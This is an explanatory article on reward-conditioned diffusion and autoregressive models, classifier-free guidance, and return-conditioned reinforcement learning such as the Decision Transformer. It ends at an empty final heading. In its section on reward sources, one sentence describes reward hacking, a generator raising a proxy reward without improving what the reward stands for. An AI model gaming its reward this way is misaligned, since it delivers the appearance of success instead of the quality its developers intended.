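# Reward-conditioned generative models and classifier-free guidance

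## How diffusion models generate, and what a reward label adds

A reward-conditioned generative model is a neural network that produces images, text, molecules or robot movements, and whose inputs include a number specifying how good the output should be. In training, the number is a label on each example, such as people's rating of a picture or a record of whether a robot finished its task. At sampling time, the user chooses the number, usually a high one. Classifier-free guidance is a sampling method that strengthens the number's effect on the output. Image generators use it to make pictures fit a text prompt, and the same arithmetic applies to a reward.

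### Generation as sampling

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a deep generative model as one that learns a probability distribution over high-dimensional data so that it can produce new examples that resemble the training data. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is one point in a space of 196,608 dimensions. Almost all points in that space look like static. The data distribution, p(z), has high density in the few regions where realistic pictures lie and almost none elsewhere. Nobody can write this function down. Developers have only a finite training set, which they treat as a sample from p(z), and they want a procedure that draws more samples from approximately the same distribution.

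Treating generation as sampling from a distribution suits the task because most requests have many good answers. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a dog. No single picture is best, so the text replaces the vague question of how well a picture fits with how likely it is under the distribution of dog pictures.

Conditioning means sampling with extra information in hand. Write y for that information, which may be a class name, a sentence or a reward. The model should then draw from p(z | y), the distribution of examples that carry the label y. Bayes' rule connects it to the data distribution:

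p(z | y) = p(z) · p(y | z) / p(y)

Conditioning on a label reweights every example by the probability that it would carry that label. If one picture in fifty has the top rating, conditioning on the top rating means sampling from that fiftieth. The network trains on pairs (z, y) of an example and its label and receives y as an additional input, so a single network can handle every value of y.

### Adding noise and taking it away

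Diffusion models generate by reversing a process that turns data into noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which brought the method to wide notice, put each image through 1,000 small steps. Each step shrank the pixel values slightly and added Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve. The variance of the added noise rose from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last, by which point almost nothing of the image remained. Adding noise this way involves no learning. Because a sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, a program can compute the image at any noise level directly, as a weighted sum of the clean image and a single draw of noise.

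The simplest weights follow a straight line. Let t run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean data), let z be a clean example and let ε be a draw of noise of the same size. The noisy example at time t is

xₜ = t·z + (1 − t)·ε

Ho and colleagues, like much of the literature, run the clock the other way, with clean data at 0.

Training repeats one small exercise. The program picks an example z, a random time t and fresh noise ε, mixes them, and feeds xₜ and t to the network. It compares the network's output with the clean z and adjusts the network to lower the squared error. The network cannot recover z exactly, since many clean examples could have led to the same noisy one. Under squared error the best possible output is their average, weighted by how probable each of them is given the noisy input:

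D(x, t) = E[z | xₜ = x]

This function is the denoiser. A toy data set shows why a single call to it does not produce a sample. Suppose the data consist of two numbers, −1 and +1, in equal shares. The denoiser is then D(x, t) = tanh(t·x / (1 − t)²). At t = 0 its output is 0 whatever the noise, a value that never occurs in the data. For photographs, the output at t = 0 is a blur, the average of all the pictures in the training set. At t = 0.5 and x = 0.3 the output is 0.54, which lies between the two data values but closer to +1. At t = 0.9 the same x gives 1 to within rounding.

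Samplers therefore work in small steps. They start from pure noise, compute the denoiser's estimate, move the noisy image a short way towards it, and then compute a new estimate. As the noise shrinks, fewer clean examples are compatible with the current image, so the estimate averages over fewer of them and becomes sharper.

### Score, denoiser and velocity

The network can predict the noise, a score or a velocity instead of the clean example. Ho and colleagues trained theirs to predict the noise after finding early on that predicting the clean image gave worse samples.

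The score is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, ∇ log pₜ(x), and points in the direction in which that density rises fastest. The term does not refer to a rating or a reward. A density must integrate to one over the whole space, and for images nobody can compute the constant that ensures this. Using the score avoids the problem because the constant drops out of the gradient of the logarithm.

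The velocity is the direction and speed at which a sample should move from noise to data. Along a single straight line from noise ε to a data point z, it is z − ε. Many such lines can cross the same point x at time t, and the velocity u(x, t) there is the average of z − ε over those lines.

For a given x and t, any one of these quantities determines the others. With the straight-line mixture the conversions are short:

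| Quantity | Meaning | Computed from the denoiser D |
|---|---|---|
| Noise estimate | average noise contained in x | (x − t·D) / (1 − t) |
| Score | direction of steepest rise in log-density | (t·D − x) / (1 − t)² |
| Velocity | average direction of travel from noise to data | (D − x) / (1 − t) |

In the toy example, at t = 0.5 and x = 0.3, the denoiser's output of 0.54 corresponds to a score of −0.13 and a velocity of 0.47. The score is negative because it points towards 0, where noisy values are most common while the two clusters still overlap this much. The velocity is positive because it also accounts for the clusters moving apart as the noise decreases, and it carries the sample towards +1.

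Lai and colleagues prove the equivalence for every schedule that mixes data and Gaussian noise linearly. They also show that training on the different targets minimises the same squared error, up to weights that depend on the noise level. In practice, those weights matter a good deal. Ho and colleagues trained one noise-predicting network with the weights from the likelihood calculation and another with equal weights at all noise levels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, equal weights lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 13.51 to 3.17. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

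### Flow matching

Flow matching, the subject of *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022), trains the velocity directly. With the straight-line mixture, the loss is

L = E ‖u(xₜ, t) − (z − ε)‖²

where the average runs over training examples, times and draws of noise. The program mixes an example with noise, asks the network for a velocity, and penalises its squared distance from z − ε.

Training on z − ε teaches the network the averaged velocity, although z − ε differs from one pair to the next even when the lines pass through the same point. Holderrieth and Erives prove that this loss equals the error against the true averaged velocity plus a constant that does not depend on the network, so minimising one minimises the other. Because of the averaging, samples generally travel along curves even though every training line is straight. Training never has to simulate a full path from noise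 to data, which keeps the amount of compute low. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 and Meta's video generator Movie Gen were trained with this loss.

Diffusion and flow matching are closely related. Lai and colleagues show that changing the time variable and rescaling turns any linear mixture of data and Gaussian noise into the straight-line mixture commonly used in flow matching. Differences in practice come from the training weights, the step sizes and the sampler.

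### Deterministic and random samplers

A trained velocity field yields a deterministic sampler. It solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx/dt = u(x, t), in steps of length h:

x ← x + h·u(x, t)

All the randomness sits in the starting noise, so the same start always leads to the same image. A random sampler adds fresh noise at every step and compensates with a push along the score, which makes the equation a stochastic differential equation (SDE). One step reads

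x ← x + h·(u(x, t) + ½σ²·s(x, t)) + σ·√h·ε

where s is the score, ε is a new draw of noise and σ sets how much of it enters. Setting σ to zero recovers the deterministic sampler. Individual paths look quite different under the two rules, smooth in one case and jagged in the other. With an exact network and vanishingly small steps, however, the distribution of samples at each time is the same for every σ. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, established this correspondence for diffusion models by deriving an ODE that samples from the same distribution as the SDE.

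The choice of sampler affects the results in practice, because trained networks make errors and samplers take a finite number of steps. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues used the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and got an FID of 3.24 for the random sampler and 3.59 for the deterministic one at 1,000 steps, with no gap at 2,000. With another schedule, in which the noise variance grows without limit, the deterministic sampler did far worse, with an FID of 15.41 against 4.98 at 1,000 steps and still 10.54 against 4.88 at 2,000. Holderrieth and Erives accordingly treat the best σ as something to find by trial for each trained model. The equivalence between samplers also requires the velocity and the score to belong to the same sequence of noisy distributions, and guidance generally breaks this condition.

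### Autoregressive models

Most language models generate by another route. An autoregressive model treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and factors its probability by the chain rule:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The network outputs a probability for every possible next token given all the earlier ones. The sampler draws a token, appends it and runs the network again. The probabilities at each step sum to one, so multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the exact probability the model assigns to that text. However, the model has to produce tokens one at a time in a fixed order. The developer can easily condition the model by putting the condition, such as a reward label, at the front of the sequence as extra tokens. Tokens are discrete, so a sampler can't follow a gradient from one word to another, and guidance has to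 act on the next-token probabilities instead.

### Where rewards come from

Some rewards come from human raters, who tend to find it easier to compare two outputs than to grade one. Developers therefore often collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. This network assigns a number r to each output, such that the probability of a rater preferring output a to output b is 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). If a scores one point higher than b, raters prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time. Other rewards need no rater, such as whether a program passes a test suite or whether a robot has put the cup on the shelf.

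Molecule design uses both measured and computed rewards. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a protein reward model from laboratory assays, which pair sequences with measured properties such as binding affinity. Those data sets are often small, so designers use features from larger pretrained models, or take the output of the structure predictor AlphaFold 3 or the docking program AutoDock as the reward. For images, a typical reward model is the LAION Aesthetic Predictor, which estimates visual appeal.

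Many of these numbers are proxies, and a generator can raise a proxy without improving what it stands for, a failure known as reward hacking. The numbers also differ in whether they come with a gradient. Physics software usually returns a number for a molecule but no gradient, so methods that need the reward's gradient can't use it. Reward labels still work in this case, because training on them requires only the number.

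### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Chasing a reward pulls a generator away from its original distribution, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over samples from p, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the sample is under p than under q:

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x)) dx

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.51 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.37, in natural logarithms. KL(p ‖ q) is infinite when p gives positive probability to outcomes that have zero probability under q. A model that minimises the divergence from the data distribution to its own must therefore give some probability to everything in the data. Lai and colleagues show that minimising this divergence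 is the same as maximising the likelihood of the training examples.

The divergence also serves as a penalty. Uehara and colleagues describe a common objective that maximises the average reward minus α times KL(p ‖ p_pre), where p_pre is the pretrained model's distribution. The optimal p is proportional to p_pre(x) · exp(r(x)/α). Suppose the pretrained model produces two outputs equally often, with rewards 1 and 0. The better output then comes up 73% of the time at α = 1 and 98% of the time at α = 0.25. An output that the pretrained model would never produce still has zero probability at any α.

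### Asking, and asking harder

Reward labels offer another way to get high-reward outputs. The user supplies a target reward as y, and the model samples from p(z | y). Classifier-free guidance can strengthen the target's effect by running the model both with and without it and extrapolating along the difference between the two predictions.

Researchers strengthened guidance because plain conditional samples in image generation matched their prompts too loosely. Holderrieth and Erives attribute this to possible underfitting and to errors in image–text pairs from the web. They say almost every AI-generated image or video now relies heavily on guidance. However, the extrapolation means the samples no longer follow p(z | y). Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, identify two theoretical questions this raises: which distribution the guided samples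 come from, and which measure of quality guidance should be expected to improve.

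## Training a model on reward-labelled data

To train a reward-conditioned model, the developer rates every training example, converts the ratings into labels, and feeds each label to the network along with its example. The architecture and loss do not need to change. The developer's choices in these steps determine what a target reward means when a user later requests it.

### Rating the data

In robotics and games, logged data usually includes the reward already. For images, a reward model has to rate every picture. In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on seven reward labels at once. Rating 16 million images with all seven reward models took 369 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the compute used to prepare the data, while writing synthetic captions took more than half.

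The rater should not have been trained on the examples it rates. In one experiment, *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion* (Dufour, Besnier and colleagues, 2024) used a network's confidence in its own output as the label. Networks tend to be confident about everything in their training set, so labels from a network trained on the same data would have hardly varied, and the generative model would have learned little from them. The team therefore rated each of two data sets with a network trained on the other.

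Raw ratings also use unrelated scales. In the MIRO experiments, a model without reward labels averaged 5.18 on an aesthetic rating and 0.25 on HPSv2, a model of human preference. One remedy is to rescale the rewards. In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) scaled the total reward of each robot trajectory to between 0 and 1 and requested 1 at sampling time. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) describes the same default but reports tuning the target between 0.5 and 1.5 for each task to get the best results from guidance, so users still have to search for a good target after rescaling.

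### Equal-count bins, equal-width bins and raw numbers

The other common remedy is to sort the ratings into bins and use the bin's index as the label. For MIRO, the developers rated a representative part of the data, sorted the ratings, and cut the list into groups of equal size, so that every label, including the top one, has the same number of training examples.

The drawback of equal-count bins is that the top label covers a wide range of ratings. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With eight equal-count bins, the top bin starts at 1.15 and averages 1.65, so it includes good examples as well as exceptional ones. With eight equal-width bins between −3 and 3, and any outliers placed in the end bins, the top bin starts at 2.25 and averages 2.6. But it contains only 1.2% of the examples, compared with 27% in each of the two middle bins, so the network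 learns least about the top label, which users will request most often.

Conditioning on the reward as a raw number avoids bin edges. The network treats the reward as continuous, so what it learns from one example can apply to others with similar rewards, and the user can request any value. However, there are still few examples at the extremes, and if the rewards are rescaled, one outlier can squeeze the rest into a narrow range. In *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022) wanted designs with higher rewards than any in the training data, which a user can't request by choosing the top bin. They caution that the model may not have generalised to such rewards and may produce invalid designs.

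Dufour and colleagues compared equal-width and equal-count bins for MIRO and found that they performed about equally well. Both scored 57 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the objects, counts, colours and positions named in a prompt appear in the picture. Equal-width bins scored higher on positions (26 against 19), and equal-count bins scored higher on ImageReward, a model of human preference (1.06 against 0.98). A scheme with finer divisions at the top of the range raised the aesthetic rating from 6.28 to 6.40 but lowered the GenEval score to 54. This fits the idea that a narrower top label is a stricter condition, though the differences are small enough to be noise.

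Dufour and colleagues (2024) compared binned labels with raw numbers. Their generator received a map of which object belongs where, plus a label for each pixel giving the map's reliability at that point. Without text prompts, raw labels gave an FID of 60.2 and five equal-count bins gave 63.5, against 74.4 with no labels. Dufour and colleagues note that the reliability map also leaks spatial information about the scene. Raw numbers may have done better because they leak more of it. A single averaged label for the whole image, which leaks no spatial information, gave 74.7, no better than having no label.

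### Getting the label into the network

Networks operate on vectors, so the label must be converted into a vector, called an embedding. Ajay and colleagues passed the numerical label through a small separate network. MIRO represents the bin index by sines and cosines of several frequencies, which gives neighbouring bins similar vectors. It then converts each vector to the size of a text token's embedding and appends it to the prompt, so the network processes rewards and words in the same way. Language models take the label as a control token, and some robot policies receive it as text, such as "Advantage: positive".

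A network can also learn to ignore its label. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) first joined the label to the other inputs and got very inconsistent results. Training became more reliable when they used the label to scale the network's internal signals, for instance by gating them, which makes the output depend on the label almost unavoidably.

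### The loss and condition dropout

The flow-matching loss stays the same, except that the network now computes u(xₜ, t, y) instead of u(xₜ, t). The loss gives equal weight to reproducing bad pictures under low labels and good pictures under high ones. The user expresses a preference for quality only at sampling time, by choosing the target reward.

Classifier-free guidance also needs a prediction made without the label. Condition dropout trains the model to make this prediction by replacing the label with a null symbol ∅, with some fixed probability, before each training step. In *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024) write this as a random mask on the label, so that a single network fits both the conditional and the unconditional score. They set the probability to one half to simplify the theory and note that other rates pose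 no real difficulty. Ajay and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the null symbol.

When the label is missing, the best the network can do is average over the labels the example might have had:

D(x, t, ∅) = Σ_y p(y | xₜ = x) · D(x, t, y)

The unconditional branch is therefore a blend of all the conditional ones. Each enters with the probability of its label given the noisy input.

### What the network learns

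With enough data and capacity, the network learns p(z | y), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(z) · p(y | z). For example, a data set might contain only three kinds of output, A, B and C, which raters label "high" or "low". The raters don't always agree, so each output has some chance of a "high" label.

| Output | Share of the data | Chance of "high" | Product | Share given "high" | Share given "low" |
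|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.38, the overall share of "high" labels in the data. Dividing each product by 0.38 gives the distribution from which the model samples when the user asks for "high". The share of samples that are C, the best output, rises from a fifth to nearly half, and the chance that a rater would label a new sample "high" rises from 0.38 to 0.64.

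It doesn't rise to 1, because A sometimes received a "high" label in the data and the model reproduces those cases in proportion. If the labels came from a reward model that always gives the same output the same label, every sample from an exact conditional model would get the requested label. With human raters or games of chance, the same output can get different labels, so some samples may not get the requested one.

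Training on labels also preserves the original distribution. Mixing the "high" and "low" columns in proportions 0.38 and 0.62 gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Beckham and colleagues describe conditional generation in these terms. A joint model is p(z | y) times the distribution of rewards in the training data, and a user asks for high rewards by replacing that reward distribution with a different one.

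### Features that come along with the reward

The rule doesn't distinguish between features that cause a high rating and features that happen to accompany one. Conditioning on "high" multiplies the frequency of any feature by p("high" | feature) / p("high"). Suppose C consists of photographs by professionals, who sign their work, and nobody signs A or B. Even if signatures have no effect on the ratings, the share of signed pictures rises from 20% to 47% when the user asks for "high", because the ratio is 0.9 / 0.38, or about 2.4. The network cannot determine from the labels alone whether the signature or the composition caused the high ratings.

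In the MIRO experiments, a label altered more than the quality it measured. Training with only the aesthetic label raised the aesthetic score from 5.18 to 6.65 but lowered the GenEval score from 52 to 33. Even on prompts that name a single object, the score fell from 94 to 74. A likely reason is that the most attractive pictures in web data aren't the ones that best match their captions. These samples also used guidance, which exaggerates everything the model has learned to associate with the label, so conditioning without guidance would probably lower GenEval less.

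Labels also reflect the rater's blind spots. In the 2024 paper, the labels came from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which scored how well each picture fit its caption. For a prompt about a raccoon in an astronaut suit looking out of a window, lowering the label removed the window first, while some of the raccoon's features remained even at the lowest label. Dufour and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, which may give more weight to the main subject than to the background.

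### Discarding or reweighting data instead

A simpler method is to discard the data labelled "low" and train an ordinary model on the rest. In the example, 38% of the data would remain, with A, B and C in shares of 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47. Conditioning on "high" gives the same distribution, so with unlimited data neither method produces better outputs for that label.

When data is limited, the filtered and labelled models differ. Filtering discards 62% of the examples, although poor pictures still show how light, faces and furniture look. The labelled model learns these things from all the data and uses the label only for what distinguishes good pictures from bad ones. It can also generate pictures at any requested reward level, and it provides the second prediction that guidance needs.

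Reward-weighted training keeps all the data but multiplies each example's loss by a weight that grows with its reward. The model then learns a distribution proportional to p(z) times the weight. If the reward r is the chance of a "high" label and the weight is exp(r/α) with α = 0.25, the shares become 0.07, 0.22 and 0.71, and the chance of "high" reaches 0.76. This shifts the distribution further toward high reward than conditioning does, and a smaller α shifts it further still. But changing α requires retraining the model. A few heavily weighted examples can also dominate the loss, which reduces the effective number of training examples.

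### From upside-down reinforcement learning to image generators

This way of using rewards comes largely from reinforcement learning. Many standard methods train a network to predict the reward an action will bring, then favour the action with the highest predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the reward an input to the network and the action its output. The input acts as a command to collect a certain reward within a certain time.

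Each training example is labelled in hindsight with the reward the agent earned. If an agent collected 50 points over its last 100 steps, the action it took at the start of that stretch is a valid example for the command "50 points in 100 steps", whatever the agent had been trying to do. Srivastava and colleagues define the ideal probability of an action as the share of recorded stretches that began with it, among those that started in the current state, had the requested length and earned the requested reward. Most combinations of state, length and reward never occur in the record, so a network has to estimate the probabilities for them.

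Upside-down learning also trained only on the best episodes, so it combined labelling with discarding. Even so, one agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft could produce low rewards on request as well as high ones, with a correlation of about 0.98 between the requested and obtained reward. The method clearly beat standard algorithms in a game of dodging fireballs but was much slower to learn to balance a double pendulum. When all rewards were withheld until the end of each episode, the standard algorithms became unstable, slow or useless, while upside-down learning retained much of its performance.

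Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged that in highly random environments, hindsight shows only what can fulfil a command, not the best way to fulfil it. A later theoretical paper, *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022), reached the result stated in its title. According to the textbook-style survey *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the idea was most successful with transformers, the architecture behind language models, trained on a fixed set of recorded data.

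*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) represents each episode as a sequence of three kinds of token: the reward still to come, the state, and the action. The transformer learns to predict the actions. At run time, the user sets the first reward token, and the program subtracts each reward as the agent earns it. On most tasks, the obtained reward rose with the requested one. In the Atari game Seaquest, this worked even when the request exceeded what the best recorded episode had earned.

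On nine simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 is the level of an expert, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and plain imitation of the data averaged 46.4. Advantage-weighted regression, a form of reward-weighted training, averaged 34.3, although that figure came from other researchers' runs. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading method that predicts rewards, averaged 63.9. The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL is uncertain, because Ajay and colleagues later listed CQL at 77.6 on tasks with the same names, ahead of the Decision Transformer.

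To test whether the Decision Transformer merely imitated the best part of the data, Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary imitators on the top 10%, 25% or 40% of each data set. On eight movement tasks with plentiful data, the top-10% imitator averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer 56.1, as expected if both approach the same distribution. On Atari games, with only 1% of the available recordings, imitating only the best data worked badly. In Breakout, where 100 is a professional player's level, the top-10% imitator scored 28.5 and the Decision Transformer 267.5. In Pong, the scores were 2.5 and 106.1. Qbert was the exception among the four games, with imitation of all the data doing slightly better than either method.

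In 2022 Ajay and colleagues applied diffusion to the same problem in the Decision Diffuser. Given a target reward, it generates a sequence of future states from noise, and a second network infers the action that leads from the current state to the next. They expected plain conditioning to remain "polluted" by the mediocre behaviour in the data, like the 13% of A that remains in the three-output example, so they added condition dropout and guidance. The Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on the nine movement tasks. It is hard to say how much of its gain over the Decision Transformer is due to guidance, because the architecture and the way of choosing actions also changed.

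Dufour and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to noisy captions in a method called coherence-aware diffusion. Images and captions from the web often match badly, and developers usually discard the worst pairs. Dufour and colleagues instead had CLIP rate each pair, sorted the pairs by rating into eight bins of equal count, and gave the network each pair's bin as a label. For comparison, they trained one model without labels, one without the pairs in the three lowest bins, and one with each pair's loss weighted by its rating. They tested each model at the guidance strength that gave its best FID. They computed FID from CLIP's features, so their values are not comparable with the FID values above.

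| Training method | FID (lower is better) | Match with the prompt, by CLIP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 91.9 | 25.96 |
| Loss weighted by rating | 98.3 | 25.15 |
| Three lowest bins discarded | 85.8 | 26.52 |
| Label given to the network | 69.4 | 26.16 |

Weighting the loss gave worse results on both measures than leaving training unchanged. Discarding data gave the best match with the prompt by a small margin, while labelling it gave much more realistic images. Thirty-six people compared pairs of images and preferred the labelled model's images for quality in 95% of cases and for fit to the prompt in 89%. However, the labelled model also used a different form of guidance, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

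The model needs no condition dropout for guidance because its low-label prediction can replace the unconditional one. It learns to rely less on the caption when the label is low, so at the lowest label it behaves like an unconditional model. In a version trained on object classes, images generated at the lowest label matched the requested class no more often than chance, but looked nearly as realistic as those generated at higher labels.

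In the same paper, filtering out data was competitive with labelling it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object, after the researchers deliberately corrupted the class names. At a medium level of corruption and without guidance, the model trained on filtered data produced the requested class more often than the one trained on labelled data (33.8% against 32.7%) but had a worse FID (10.2 against 9.1). Filtering also gave better accuracy but less realism at the milder and harsher levels. On the much smaller CIFAR-10, filtering gave a worse FID than leaving the corrupted names in.

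## What asking for a high reward can and cannot deliver

Conditioning a model on a target reward a doesn't guarantee that its samples will reach that reward. The shortfall, which is a minus the average true reward of the samples, can be large even without guidance and with plenty of training data.

### Targets beyond the data

Conditioning on a reward higher than any in the training data is not well defined, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the label, which is zero for a reward that never occurs. A network that takes the reward as a raw number still produces an output, but that output depends on how the network extrapolates from the labels in its training data.

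In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved an upper bound on the shortfall in a simplified setting. A developer has n₂ examples with noisy reward labels and a much larger number, n₁, without labels. The developer fits a reward model to the labelled examples, uses it to label the others, trains a conditional diffusion model on those and samples with target a. Each example is a list of D numbers, but all the examples lie in a flat subspace of only d dimensions, where they follow a Gaussian distribution. The reward rises linearly in one direction within the subspace, and anything outside the subspace incurs a penalty. The penalty reflects problems such as protein design, where sequences unlike natural proteins tend to be unstable.

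With high probability, the shortfall is no larger than the sum of these errors:

| Source of error | Effect of a higher target | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model misjudges the requested examples | Grows in proportion to a once a is large | Shrinks roughly as 1/√n₂ |
| The diffusion model misses the requested distribution within the subspace | Grows in proportion to a up to about d, then as a² | Shrinks as 1/n₁^(1/6) |
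| Samples leave the subspace | Samples land further outside it; the penalty depends on the task | Shrinks slowly as n₁ grows |

An example shows why the first error grows with the target. Suppose the data spread equally in all directions and the reward model has learned a slightly wrong direction, so that one step along it raises the true reward by 0.9 instead of 1. Samples generated with target *a* are about *a* steps along the learned direction, and their true reward averages 0.9*a*. The shortfall is 0.2 at a target of 2 and 1 at a target of 10.

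The second error grows faster because the diffusion model was trained on few examples like the ones requested. Yuan and colleagues derive the switch from a to a² for the special case in which the shape of the Gaussian is known. Halving the second error takes 64 times as many unlabelled examples.

The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it can't give the target at which a particular model will fail. In a simulation with d = 16 and D = 64, the average reward of the samples at first rose almost in line with the target, then dropped as the target rose further. The rewards of individual samples also spread out and fell below the target.

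Fu and colleagues later proved a similar result without a separate reward model. Their diffusion model trains directly on n examples with noisy rewards. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the expected shortfall is at most of the order of

T(a) · L · n^(−β/(d + 1 + 2β))

where L is the largest possible size of the reward, d is the dimension of the data and β measures how smooth the distribution is. For d = 10 and β = 2, halving this quantity takes about 180 times as many examples. T(a) compares the network's error at target a with its average error over the training labels, in the worst case over all networks of the given size. Training barely penalises errors at a label that is rare in the data, so T(a) can be very large there.

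The proof measures the shortfall from the average reward that an exact conditional model would achieve, not from the requested reward *a*. These can differ widely. If no output can earn more than L, a request for 2L will fall short by at least L, however much data the developer collects. Noisy labels also create a gap, even when the requested reward is well within the range of the data.

Developers can test how well a model extrapolates to higher rewards without building and testing new designs. Beckham and colleagues split the data at a reward threshold, train on the examples below it and validate on those above it. A model with a low loss on the validation examples has learned something about rewards higher than any in its training data.

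### Rewards that came from luck

Even a reward that occurs often in the data can be a bad target. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always gives 5. The data contain both actions equally often. Every episode with a reward of 10 used action 1, so a model asked for 10 always picks action 1, which gives an average reward of only 1.

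Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyse an example with the same structure. The return is the total reward of an episode, and conditioning on it reweights the actions in the data:

p(action | state, return) = p(action | state) · p(return | state, action) / p(return | state)

The middle factor is the chance that an action produces exactly the requested return. The formula does not include the action's average return. More data can't help, because the model has already learned this distribution correctly.

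In the two-action example, the user could get the better action by asking for 5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a case with no good target. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90%. Both actions then produce the same number of successes, so a model asked for 1 picks each half the time and averages 0.5. This is better than the data's average of 0.18 but far below the 0.9 it would get by always picking the good action. The only other return in the data is 0, and asking for that gives a worse result.

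Return conditioning does work when luck plays almost no part. For episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here ε is the largest probability that an action does not have its usual result. For each starting state, some share of the recorded episodes earned the requested return, and α is the smallest of these shares. The program must also subtract each reward from the target return as the agent earns it, as the Decision Transformer does.

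If nothing is random except the starting state, ε is zero and the agent earns exactly the return the user requests, provided that return appears in the data. Even a little randomness weakens this guarantee quickly. For 10 steps and a return found in 1% of episodes, ε = 0.0001 allows a shortfall of about 1 out of a possible 10. At ε = 0.001, the allowed shortfall is about 10, the entire possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

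The requirement that the data contain the return is also hard to meet. In another of their examples, where nothing is random, learning the better first action takes about 10^(H/2) episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode, because episodes good enough to reveal that action are so rare. For 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes. Methods that learn to predict future rewards need less data in such cases because they can join the good beginning of one episode to the good ending of another. Return conditioning generally can't do this, since each label describes a whole episode.

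Brandfonbrener and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation of a point moving around a plane. The point earned a reward of 1 in a central goal region, −1 in a ring around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The recorded paths were random walks, which tend to spend more time in the ring than in the goal, so few if any had a positive total. The return-conditioned agents never learned to earn a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, though not as well as the best reward-predicting method. On standard benchmarks, reward-predicting methods performed best on most of the data sets. Return conditioning did best on small, high-quality data sets, such as 25 human demonstrations of a pen-handling task.

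Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, with unlimited data and a perfect network, a model reliably achieves a goal if and only if learning that an episode reached the goal would not change the odds of any chance event in it. The two-action example breaks this condition. Among the episodes that earned 10, action 1 won every time, although it wins only one time in ten overall, so the model imitates behaviour that would make sense only if the gamble never failed.

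In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the return-conditioned Decision Transformer won 57% of games at its best target return. It did no better with 5 million frames of data than with a twentieth as many. ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, replaces each episode's return with the average return of its group. It groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict its chance events. ESPER won 81% of games, while the reward-predicting method Conservative Q-Learning won 70%. However, ESPER needs a good learned model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

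Labelling by advantage fixes the two-action example in a similar way. An action's advantage is how much better its expected outcome is than the policy's average in the same situation. The average reward here is 3, so action 1 has an advantage of −2 and action 2 has an advantage of +2. Every example of action 1 gets the same label, whether its reward was 10 or 0. A model asked for a positive advantage therefore always picks action 2, which has an expected reward of 5. Advantage labels also solve the case with no good target, where the good action has an advantage of +0.72 and the bad one −0.08. Some robot policies are trained on advantage labels.

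The label must reflect the expected outcome, though. Subtracting 3 from each recorded return would give the lucky wins a label of +7, and a request for +7 would select action 1 again. Rounding these labels to "positive" and "negative" would mostly fix this, because action 1 would then make up only one in eleven of the positive examples, and a model asked for "positive" would average a return of 4.6. In practice, a network has to estimate the expected outcome, and its errors end up in the labels.

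### Labels that are wrong

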